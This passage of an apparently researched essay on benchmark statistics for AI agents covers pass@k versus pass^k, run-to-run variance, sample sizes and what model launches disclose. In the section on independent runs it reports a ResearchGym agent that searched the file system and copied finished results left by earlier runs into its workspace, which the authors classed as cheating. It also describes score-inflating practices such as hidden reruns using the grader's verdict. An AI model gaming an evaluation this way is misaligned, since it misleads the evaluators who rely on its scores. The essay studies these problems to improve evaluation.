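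The same paper describes a figure of 24.9 points in two incompatible ways. The results section calls it the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, which Devstral-2 achieved with R2E-Gym at temperature zero. The introduction and conclusion call it the largest gap between the best and worst cases. The second description must be a mistake, because DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 and pass^5 are 37.4 points apart.

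A larger test at Microsoft shows how much the choice of measure can change a comparison. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or granting an employee access to an application. An attempt passed only if it left the company's records in the right state, with no unwanted changes. Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by about nine points on pass@1 (66.5% to 57.4%) and by about 30 points on pass^20 (47.5% to 17.6%).

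The smaller model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 10.9% every time. Its single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) was 51.7%. Someone who saw only the 89.4% might think the model was nearly ready to replace a clerk. Gaps also appear with fewer attempts. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts (pass@3) was typically two to three times the share solved in all three (pass^3).

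A large *k* also magnifies faults in the test. If machine faults spoil 1% of attempts at random, an agent that would otherwise always solve a task has only an 82% chance of passing 20 times in a row. If a grader wrongly accepts 2% of bad solutions at random, an agent that can never solve a task still has a 33% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Either fault changes pass@1 by at most two percentage points.

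### Ways to raise a headline score

A team can give its agent several tries and still publish one result per task. How much this raises the score depends on what the team repeats and how it chooses which result to publish.

Publishing the best of several whole runs raises the reported score by a fairly small amount. For a typical agent on SWE-bench Verified, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs will be about 1.7 points above the average. (The best run may also be one that broke the rules, as in the study of flight delays.) Quietly rerunning every failed task once raises the score much more. It turns pass@1 into pass@2, which adds about 11 points for the same agent, according to the formula for restarts. In the four-task example, it would raise the expected score from 45% to 57.5%.

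Such reruns need the grader's verdict, which an agent working for a real user wouldn't have. A fairer method is to make *k* attempts and have a program choose one to submit without seeing the hidden tests. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) calls the resulting success rate Best@k. Best@k cannot exceed pass@k, because the program can't choose a correct solution if none of the attempts is correct. If the program chose at random, the expected Best@k would equal pass@1.

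When an agent makes several attempts at a task, its score depends on the program that picks which one to submit. In *SWE-World* (2026), a coding agent solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task, and 68.2% when a model trained to predict test results picked one of eight attempts. Two other selection models reached only 59.4% and 59.6%. *R2E-Gym* (2025) also used selection to reach 51% on the same benchmark, which it announced as a record for agents with open-weight models, so that score should not be compared with another agent's ordinary pass@1.

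Another way to choose an answer is majority voting, which submits the most common answer among the attempts. It raises accuracy on tasks the agent usually gets right and lowers it on tasks the agent usually gets wrong. Suppose three attempts vote in the four-task example, and all wrong answers to a task are the same. Task B's success rate would rise from 60% to 70% and task C's would fall from 20% to zero, lowering the average from 45% to 42.5%. Voting does better if wrong answers differ, because a correct answer can then win with fewer than half the votes.

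Coding agents often seem to repeat the same mistake. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, but on 19 of the tasks all five patches failed. The failed patches for the same task were far more alike than patches for different tasks, which Mehta takes as evidence that the agent kept misreading the problem in the same way. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, since patches for one bug tend to touch the same code. Still, choosing among the five attempts could not have solved any of these 19 tasks, and anyone who took close agreement between the attempts as a sign of correctness would have been misled.

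### When selection is part of the agent

Selecting among candidate solutions is still legitimate. If a developer builds an agent that writes eight patches, tests them and submits one, that submission is the agent's single attempt, and the whole system's success rate is its pass@1.

For the selection to be fair, the agent has to choose among its attempts using only information that it would also have when a user runs it, such as the project's existing tests. It has to follow the same procedure on every task and make its final choice before the hidden grader runs. The team also needs to report the selection step and how much computing it used. Eight attempts use roughly eight times as much computing as one, so a reader who wants to know whether the underlying model is better needs a comparison at equal computing, or a score without selection.

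Picking the best of several attempts also requires that the rejected ones do no harm. A coding agent can throw away seven bad patches, but an agent that handles refunds can't make eight attempts on a customer's real account and keep the best. It could make them on a copy of the records, if the company has one. Milletarì and Kundu add that retries can be undesirable on long tasks, even when they eventually succeed, because each one takes so much time and computing.

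### Consistency in fifteen models

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, examined whether newer models have become more consistent as well as more accurate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 that earlier researchers had found to contain errors. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where its provider allowed that.

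If *p̂*ᵢ is the share of attempts at task *i* that succeeded, their measure of outcome consistency is

*C* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (2*p̂*ᵢ − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The four tasks in the example contribute 1, 0.04, 0.36 and 1, so the agent's consistency is 0.60. (An early preprint of the study contained a mistake in this calculation.)

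Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models they tested. Their twelve measures also include whether an agent can handle a reworded request and whether it can identify when it is likely to be wrong. Accuracy rose steadily over two years of model releases, but a combined reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more between runs.

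Another possible explanation is the consistency formula. When an agent's chance of success on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency on that task falls from 0.64 to 0, although every user would prefer the improved agent. Weak models can score well on consistency by failing reliably, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect this is why some models are more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions. Low consistency in a stronger model may therefore mean that it sometimes solves tasks that weaker models almost always fail. Pass^k doesn't reward reliable failure, so it is the better measure for someone choosing an agent.

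Consistency scores also depend on the number of attempts. If an agent's true chance of success on every task is 50%, its expected score is 0.2 with five attempts per task and 0.33 with three, because so few attempts rarely split evenly between successes and failures. Scores from studies with different numbers of attempts are not directly comparable.

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that reliability will improve on its own as models get better. They agree that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are. Their evidence that reliability is improving slowly comes from only two benchmarks, with one harness for each. They also warn that testing at temperature zero may overestimate the reliability of agents that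 work best at a higher temperature, although temperature zero did not make scores steadier in the 120 runs of SWE-bench Verified.

### Why desktop agents succeed only sometimes

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 361 tasks from OSWorld, the desktop benchmark. When GPT-5 attempted the tasks ten times in their harness, Agent S3, it solved about 78% of them at least once but only about 36% every time. To find the causes of this inconsistency, they changed one condition at a time, ran the tasks three times under each condition, and counted how many tasks entered or left the group that the agent solved in all three runs.

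The first test combined temperature zero with batch-invariant computation to remove randomness from three smaller models. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. All three models still had tasks that they completed on some runs and failed on others. Since the models' calculations should have been repeatable, something on the desktop probably differed between runs.

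Agents can be sensitive to small differences of this kind. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, dock position and time zone, none of which affected the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a statistically significant drop. GPT-5's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi K2.5's barely changed.

Unclear instructions had a larger effect. In one task, the agent must make Times New Roman the default font, but the instructions don't specify whether the change should apply to the open document or to all future ones. The grader accepts only a change to all future documents. The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions to include what the grader checks, and corrected 25 of the rewrites by hand. In a separate test, they kept the original wording but told the agent whenever it had failed, and allowed up to five retries.

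| Model | Original pass@1 | Original pass^3 | Clearer instructions, pass@1 | Clearer instructions, pass^3 | With retries, pass@1 | With retries, pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6 | 45.4 | 68.1 | 57.6 | 64.5 | 55.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 73.1 | 67.3 | 73.2 | 66.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8 | 35.7 | 55.5 | 38.2 | 62.3 | 49.6 |

Clearer instructions raised both measures for every model. The gap between the measures narrowed for GPT-5 and Claude but widened slightly for Kimi, so success became more common but not always more consistent. Part of the original inconsistency arguably came from the benchmark's ambiguous instructions, because an agent that switches between two reasonable meanings of "default font" will pass on some runs and fail on others.

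The retry results also show that telling an agent only that its attempt failed, without explaining why, can raise its score. Kimi's pass@1 rose by 11.5 points this way. A harness that passed the grader's verdict to the agent without this being reported would produce the same gain, and the published score would still show one result per task.

Finally, the researchers gave each agent a plan drawn from its earlier successes and failures, and revised the plan once. Compared with clearer instructions alone, pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi, but fell slightly for Claude. The plans relied on the grader's verdicts on earlier runs, so a user would need another way to know which runs had worked.

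### Choosing a measure

| Use of the agent | Most useful measure |
|---|---|
| It gets one try and nobody checks the result | pass@1, averaged over several runs |
| The user can check results cheaply and discard failures | pass@k and the cost of *k* attempts |
| The same task recurs and every failure is serious | pass^k |
| It chooses among its own drafts | pass@1 of the whole system, with the cost |
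| A firm is deciding which tasks to hand over | Success rate on each task |

Pass@k suits software repairs with thorough tests, or mathematical proofs that a computer can check, because the user needs only one success and the check identifies it. Without a trustworthy check, the user can't tell which attempt succeeded, and so can't get the benefit that pass@k describes.

Pass^k is less useful for a varied workload, because pass@1 is enough to estimate how many requests will fail. If an agent handles 1,000 different requests and its pass@1 on such requests is 90%, about 100 will fail, whether it fails consistently on certain requests or unpredictably on all of them. Consistency determines what the firm can do about those failures. If the agent always fails on group bookings, the firm can send those to a person, but if failures are random, someone has to check all 1,000 results. Rabanser and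 colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, yet unacceptable when nobody does.

Evaluators should choose *k* to match the intended use. Pass@20 is irrelevant to a user who would give up after three tries. An agent with a 95% chance of completing a task has an 86% chance of succeeding three times in a row, but only a 36% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. If evaluators publish the number of successes and attempts for each task, readers can calculate pass@k and pass^k for any *k* up to the number of attempts.

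## How many runs does a fair comparison need?

Counts of successes and attempts for each task also show how precise an average score is, though the precision depends on what the score is meant to describe. A team checking whether a published score would come out again on the same tasks has to allow only for luck in the agent's attempts. A buyer predicting how the agent will do on other tasks of the same kind also has to allow for luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. More runs reduce the effect of the first kind of luck but not the second.

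### Luck within tasks and luck between tasks

Let *W* be the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) over the tasks, where *p*ᵢ is again the probability that the agent solves task *i*. By the earlier formula for the spread between runs, one run's score on *N* fixed tasks has a variance of *W*/*N*. Now suppose that the tasks are a random sample from a much larger collection, and let *B* be the variance of *p*ᵢ from task to task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how the two parts add up. For the average of *R* runs,

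Var(average score) = *B*/*N* + *W*/(*N* × *R*)

Only the second term shrinks as *R* grows. For tasks marked pass or fail, *W* + *B* equals *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), where *p̄* is the average success rate. An evaluator can therefore calculate *W* and *B* from the average score and the run-to-run standard deviation.

DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym averaged 34.4% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. The within-task variance *W* is therefore 500 × 0.015², or 0.1125. The total variance is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.2257, which leaves 0.1132 for the between-task variance *B*, so about half of the variance is within tasks. The table gives the resulting standard errors (the standard deviations of the estimated average score) in percentage points.

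| Runs | Standard error for the same 500 tasks | Standard error for new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.58 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.50 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. For new tasks, ten runs narrow it from ±4.2 points to ±3.1, and a thousand more runs would barely change it.

The larger collection of tasks is imaginary, since nobody drew SWE-bench Verified at random from all the software faults in the world, so one could object that the right-hand column describes nothing real. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts that luck in which tasks were chosen is irrelevant when only those particular tasks matter, as with a driving test whose questions are public or a famous open problem. But most people who read a benchmark score want to know about ability beyond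 those 500 repairs.

Lowering the temperature doesn't avoid the limit. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. With greedy decoding, the model is always right on questions where that chance was above a half and always wrong on the rest. *W* falls to zero, but *B* triples to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and none of it can be averaged away by repeating runs. Wang found the same pattern in data from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. *W* made up most of the total at a temperature of 0.8 and *B* made up most of it at 0.2, while the total barely changed.

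### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, *B*/(*B* + *W*), is the share of the variance that lies between tasks. Medical and psychological researchers use it to judge whether a test gives consistent results. It is 1 if each task gives the same result on every run and 0 if every task is equally hard. In the DeepSWE example it is 0.50. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent it is about 0.74, so an evaluator would learn less from extra runs of that agent.

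In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) propose that evaluators report this number next to accuracy. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each GAIA question.

| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o intraclass correlation | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
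| 2 | 86 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| 3 | 26 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |

On 50 questions from FRAMES, which require a model to combine facts from several documents, the order was reversed. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o with search (77.3% vs. 63.5%) but had a lower correlation (0.496 vs. 0.735).

Mustahsan and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.5 as poor and advise developers to trust an accuracy gain only if the correlation also rises. This is too strict, because the correlation depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. From the Level 3 figures, *W* is about 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5, so two attempts at the same question disagreed about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5. GPT-4o's results varied less mostly because it failed so consistently, and its correlation was low because nearly all the questions were too hard for it. On FRAMES, a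 developer following the rule would distrust GPT-5's 14-point gain.

The paper also concludes that the measure stabilizes after 8 to 16 attempts per question on easier tasks and needs 32 or more on hard ones. For GPT-4o on Level 3, it fell from 0.428 with two attempts to 0.304 with 64. Much of that fall comes from the formula, which uses the variance of the questions' average results as *B*. An average of two attempts still contains a good deal of luck, which adds *W*/2 to *B*. Accounting for this extra term predicts 0.48 with two attempts, 0.35 with eight and 0.33 with 16, close to the reported 0.43, 0.34 and 0.32. An evaluator who subtracts the term should need fewer attempts than the paper suggests.

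With so many attempts, it is easy to make the mistake of treating every result as independent. A formula in the paper does this with the 3,392 results from 64 attempts at each of the 53 Level 1 questions, which would give GPT-4o's accuracy a margin of ±1.4 points. Miller warns against this because 64 attempts at one question provide little information about other questions. The interval Mustahsan and colleagues publish, 14.0% to 31.4%, is six times as wide and is consistent with a calculation from the 53 question averages.

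### Nine runs for two points

To compare two agents on one fixed set of tasks, an evaluator needs enough runs for a real difference to stand out from the luck within tasks. The average of *n* runs has a variance of σ²/*n*, where σ is the run-to-run standard deviation, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2σ²/*n*. If the true difference is δ, the usual requirement is

runs per agent = 2(*z*_α/2 + *z*_β)² σ² / δ²

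The first *z* sets how often the test will find a difference that doesn't exist, and is 1.96 for a rate of 5%. The second sets the test's power, which is how often it will find a difference that does exist, and is 0.84 for 80%. With σ at 1.5 points and δ at 2, the formula gives 2 × 2.80² × 2.25 / 4, or 8.8, which rounds up to nine. Bjarnason and colleagues used the formula to calculate the runs needed at the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their experiment.

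| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Stricter standards also require more runs. At the median spread, detecting a 2-point difference takes 14 runs per agent if the false-alarm rate has to be 1%, and 15 if the rate stays at 5% but the power has to be 95%.

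Repeated runs take a lot of compute. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU-hours for the 80 runs they hosted themselves, or roughly 44 per run. At that rate, comparing two agents would take about 790 GPU-hours with nine runs each and about 3,150 with 36 runs each.

The formula assumes that both agents have the same σ, that the evaluator already knows it, that run scores follow a normal distribution and that runs are independent. If the spreads differ, the sum of the two variances replaces 2σ². An evaluator who has to estimate σ from the same runs needs a slightly stricter test, which raises nine runs to about ten. The effect is larger for the smallest entries in the table, because two runs per agent are hardly enough to estimate a spread. The calculation covers only random variation, so more runs would not remove a difference caused by the two teams' machines or graders.

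Estimating σ from the results on individual tasks is much better than taking the standard deviation of a few totals. Wang recommends calculating the variance of the results on each task separately, averaging over tasks and dividing by *N*. In a simulation of 100 coin-flip questions with five runs, the variance estimated from the five totals was about 500 times as variable as the one estimated question by question. The advantage will usually be smaller for real tasks because they vary in difficulty, but the method needs no extra runs. It assumes that tasks succeed or fail independently within a run. If a slowdown at the model provider hurt many tasks at once, the effect would be visible only in the totals.

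A single run per agent can be enough to detect a large difference. On 500 tasks with σ at 1.5 points, it will usually detect a true difference of 6 points. One run can't show how much an agent's results vary, but its score gives an upper limit on σ, because *W* can't exceed *p̄*(1 − *p̄*). For a score near 34% on 500 tasks, the limit is 2.1 points. An evaluator who uses this limit in place of σ will sometimes miss a real difference but will rarely mistake luck within tasks for one.

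The same arithmetic explains why Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka needed so many repeats of their single flight-delay task. The standard deviation was 0.0107, so with 52 runs per pairing they could reliably detect a difference of about 0.006. With three runs per pairing, the smallest difference they could reliably detect would have been about 0.024, more than twice the range of the six averages.

### Comparing agents task by task

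Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks once. Both solve 40 of them, agent A alone solves another 12 and agent B alone solves another 6, so A leads by 52% to 46%. The 82 tasks on which they agree don't show which is better. If the agents were equally good, each of the other 18 would be equally likely to favor either agent, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would occur 24% of the time. The six-point lead is weak evidence that A is better. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for comparing two agents with one attempt per task.

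With several runs, Miller's version compares the agents' average results on each task. The variance of the difference is

[*B*_A + *B*_B − 2 Cov(*p*_A, *p*_B) + (*W*_A + *W*_B)/*R*] / *N*

The covariance is positive when the agents tend to fail the same tasks, and it removes much of the luck between tasks, because a benchmark with many hard tasks lowers both agents' scores. The covariance doesn't affect luck within tasks, because one agent's lucky attempt doesn't make the other's any luckier. Pairing therefore helps a great deal when the claim is about new tasks, but adds nothing when it is only about the fixed ones.

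The next table shows the smallest true difference, in percentage points, that a comparison of two agents like the one in the DeepSWE example could detect with 80% power. It assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the agents' success probabilities, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Comparison on 500 tasks | 1 run each | 10 runs each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about the same tasks | 5.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
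| Claim about new tasks, paired | 6.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Claim about new tasks, unpaired | 8.4 | 6.2 | 6.0 |

Nine runs are thus enough to establish a 2-point lead on SWE-bench Verified itself, but in this example no number of runs would establish that the leader is better at repairing software in general.

Wang measured paired differences across many pairs of models and found that, when each model attempts each question once, the standard error of the difference between two models is usually about the same as that of one model's score, √[*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*N*]. In the DeepSWE example, this formula gives 2.1 points, close to the 2.3 that the assumed correlation implies. If the formula also holds for CRM-Agent-Bench, a lead there must be at least about 3.1 points to be statistically significant. The gap between first and eighth place in its main ranking was smaller, at 2.9 points (16 of 555 tasks).

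Repeated runs help most when the agents are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same version of a model, testing both on SWE-bench Verified during training. With one attempt per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging each task's results over five successive versions raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. For these models, the part of the standard error due to tasks was only about a sixth of the part due to attempts, so averaging could remove nearly all the noise.

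Luck can still account for much of the disagreement between less similar agents on individual tasks. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery in 80 artificial worlds, ran nine agents once on each world and repeated the test for four of them. Across all nine, the variance specific to an agent on a particular world was 0.086, which includes the luck of a single attempt as well as any real tendency of an agent to suit a world. The variance between repeats was 0.054 for the DeepSeek and Gemini agents, or 63% of the nine-agent figure. For the leading two, GPT and Claude, it was 0.125, higher than the nine-agent figure because they solve about half of the worlds.

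### Related tasks and small benchmarks

These standard errors are calculated as if every task were independent, but tasks often come in groups. If each group has *m* tasks and results within a group have correlation ρ, the variance is about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as large. Miller found that accounting for grouping tripled the standard error for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages.

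SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from 12 code repositories. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) analysed 129 public submissions and found a median ρ of 0.034 for tasks from the same repository. Even a value this small matters, because it is multiplied by the size of the group. If every repository had supplied 42 tasks, the factor would be 2.4, and the single-run standard error in the DeepSWE example would rise from 2.1 points to about 3.3 for a claim about new repositories. The actual groups are uneven, which increases the standard error further.

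Grouping matters most to teams that save money by testing on a subset. Qiu found that five tasks from each of eight repositories are slightly more informative than forty chosen at random from the whole benchmark, while forty tasks from two repositories are only about as informative as 26 chosen at random. Teams can't measure this loss of precision from the subset alone. When Qiu calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole repositories, they contained the agent's full-benchmark score only 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Taking ρ from ten other agents' published results raised this to 94% or 95%, and using three agents worked nearly as well. This correction is possible only because SWE-bench publishes results for each task.

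The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average score. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many results follow a normal distribution. Miller recommends it for general use in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it is too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and the figure was lower for smaller tests. If an agent solves 20 of 20 tasks, its interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly rules out any chance of failure on other tasks.

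Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, a Bayesian interval and the Wilson interval. For 20 successes in 20 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. The choice of interval hardly matters with 500 tasks and a middling score, but it does matter for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, and for the many benchmarks that have fewer.

A small benchmark is still uninformative, whichever formula the evaluator uses for the interval. Miller estimates that a test needs 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference reliably, even with all luck within questions removed. The number should be about 727. Miller assumes that both models have a *B* of 1/12 and a covariance of 1/24, which gives a variance of 1/12 for the difference, but the paper uses 1/9. On the same assumptions, the smallest difference that 89 tasks could reliably detect is about 8.6 points, however often the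 evaluator ran them.

### More tasks or more runs

Suppose a team can run 500 attempts with the DeepSWE agent and wants to know how it will do on new tasks. One attempt at each of 500 tasks gives a standard error of 2.1 points. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks give 3.7 points, and ten attempts at each of 50 give 5.0. The error from luck within tasks depends only on the total number of attempts, so spreading them over more tasks leaves it unchanged and reduces the error from differences between tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues draw the same conclusion and advise adding runs per task only when no more tasks are available.

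In practice, new tasks run out quickly because each one needs an environment, a grader and somebody to check both. Repeated runs are also the only way to measure pass^k or find out which tasks an agent handles reliably. For most comparisons, it makes sense to run every task once and add more runs only if the gap isn't already large enough. The team has to decide how many extra runs to add beforehand. If it tests for significance after every run and stops as soon as it finds a difference, it will report false differences far more than 5% of the time.

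Sometimes the main limit is the number of agents built, rather than the number of tasks or runs. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) let models rewrite the harness they use for the games of ARC-AGI-3, and repeated the whole process 27 times from the start. One harness's score had a run-to-run standard deviation of about 4 points, but the change from the original harness to its second revision had a standard deviation of 11.9 points across the 27 repetitions. The smallest average gain the experiment could detect was 6.4 to 6.7 points. Unlimited test runs of every harness would have lowered that only to about 5.9, on the paper's assumptions, and detecting a 3-point gain would take about 126 repetitions of the process. Testing whether a method of building agents works therefore requires several agents built by that method, because repeated runs of one agent measure only that agent's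 performance.

### When runs are not independent

All of this arithmetic fails if one run can influence another. In Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan's *ResearchGym* (2026), agents receive the code and data behind a published machine-learning paper, but not the paper's method, and try to beat the existing baselines. During early testing, an agent running in Claude Code could not generate some data its task required. It searched the file system, found five folders left by earlier runs, and copied about 6 megabytes of finished results from one of them into its workspace. Garikaparthi and colleagues classed this as cheating and fixed the isolation between runs before their final runs.

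An agent that inherits earlier work gets a better score than it earned, and its runs also become more alike. If any two runs have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average of *n* runs is

σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

If the correlation *r* between runs is only 0.2, ten runs give less information than four independent ones, and even unlimited runs can't bring the standard error below about 0.45σ. The correlated scores would also vary less than independent ones, so the usual error bar would shrink even though the true uncertainty is larger.

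Runs can affect each other through more than leftover files. An agent with a memory feature may save notes for its next session, and runs that share an account can use up each other's allowance, as happened between tasks with the posting limit on WebArena's copy of Reddit. Starting every attempt from a fresh copy of the environment prevents most of this. Evaluators can also plot scores in the order of the runs, where a steady rise suggests that something is carrying over. They can also compare the spread of the total scores with the spread that the individual tasks predict. A much wider spread means that something affected many tasks at once. With only a handful of runs, neither check will catch a weak dependence between them, so evaluators still have to search the trajectories for files that the agent did not create.

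## What do laboratories, leaderboards and papers disclose about their runs?

An outsider can search a run for leftover files, or calculate an error bar for its score, only if the evaluator publishes the trajectories and the result of every attempt. Model announcements usually summarize the settings instead. Companies choose which settings to mention, so two scores in the same row of a table may come from quite different tests.

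### Two launches in September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within days of each other, and both reported scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Anthropic described its tests in a system card, a long document about a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI described its tests in footnotes to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The table also covers ProgramBench, in which an agent must rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, because Anthropic changed the rules of that test.

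| | Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench | GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 55.8% | 87.6% | 57.9% |
| Attempts per task | 15 | 5 (the card's default) | Not stated |
| Temperature | Default | Default | Not stated |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum | Maximum | Whichever level scored highest |
| Harness | Claude Code, bare mode | mini-swe-agent | Not stated |
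| Time limit | Not stated (the benchmark sets 8 hours) | Six-hour limit removed | Not stated |
| Excluded tasks | None stated | 34 of 200 | None stated |
| Error bar | 1.6 to 2 points | None | None |

OpenAI's rule on effort matters because publishing the highest score from all effort levels means picking the best of several runs. If five levels were equally good and each score had a standard error of 1.6 points, the highest would be about 1.9 points too high on average, almost as large as GPT-6 Astra's 2.1-point lead over Fable 5.1. The bias would be smaller if one level was clearly best, but outsiders can't tell whether the lead is more than luck without knowing the number of attempts.

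For one benchmark, FrontierCode, Anthropic also reports Fable 5.1's score at medium effort (63.6%) instead of maximum effort, and explains why. FrontierCode fails any patch that touches a file outside the task, and at high effort the model tends to add small changes that nobody requested, so its score peaks at medium effort.

OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 64.5% on the same benchmark. A footnote says the company added instructions to the prompt, including one to avoid unrelated cleanup, and prints them in full. Anthropic found that a similar instruction reduced Fable 5.1's out-of-scope edits but published the score without it. The 0.9-point lead is therefore based on comparing a model that was told to avoid the main problem the grader flagged with one that was not. Readers can discover this only by reading both companies' notes.

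In another footnote, OpenAI corrects an unfair comparison in its table. On a set of recent flaws in Chrome, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI says the benchmark's 300-turn limit caused the low score, and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits.

On ProgramBench, Anthropic dropped the 34 tasks on which the original program passed fewer than 90% of the hidden tests. This criterion is sound because it doesn't depend on how any agent did. But Anthropic's 87.6% is a score on the other 166 tasks without a time limit, so a team that runs all 200 tasks under the six-hour limit should not expect to match it.

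Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the model released in November 2026, leaves most of the method to a separate system card. It states that the Claude models were tested with safeguards on, and that every model ran at its highest available effort unless marked otherwise. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is marked as running at medium effort on FrontierCode 2.0, where it scored 41.1%, compared with 49.1% for Fable 5.2 at "xhigh". The page doesn't explain whether medium was Gemini's best level, as it was for Fable 5.1 on the older version of FrontierCode, or just the level that was tested.

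Even an evaluator who wants to report the effort level may not know it. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, warns that some harnesses enforce or adjust the level in ways an evaluator can't see or correct.

### What does "±3.4" mean?

Anthropic gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 3.5 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, a related set of 70 scientific research tasks, although the number of attempts was similar. Anthropic attributes most of the uncertainty in the science scores to the choice of tasks, because a given model solves two-thirds of them either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time.

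That is probably only part of the reason, because the two figures seem to come from different formulas. Fable 5.1 made 990 attempts on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 15 at each of 66 tasks. Treating them all as independent gives

√(0.558 × 0.442 / 990) = 1.6 points

which matches the published figure. An error bar that covered luck in the choice of tasks could be this small only if nearly all 66 tasks were equally hard for the model, and Terminal-Bench describes their difficulty as widely spread. If half the variance lay between tasks, as for DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error for new tasks would be about 4.5 points. The 1.6 points are a reasonable margin for repeating the test on the same tasks, but too small for a claim about ability on others.

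Snorkel AI's public leaderboard for the science tasks, *Terminal-Bench-Science*, lists Fable 5.1 at 40%, ±3.4. The benchmark's first results used three attempts per task, 210 in all, and treating those attempts as independent gives a standard error of 3.4 points. The leaderboard's error bar is therefore slightly smaller than any Anthropic gives for ten or more attempts per task, and a reader who took both at face value would wrongly trust the leaderboard's score more.

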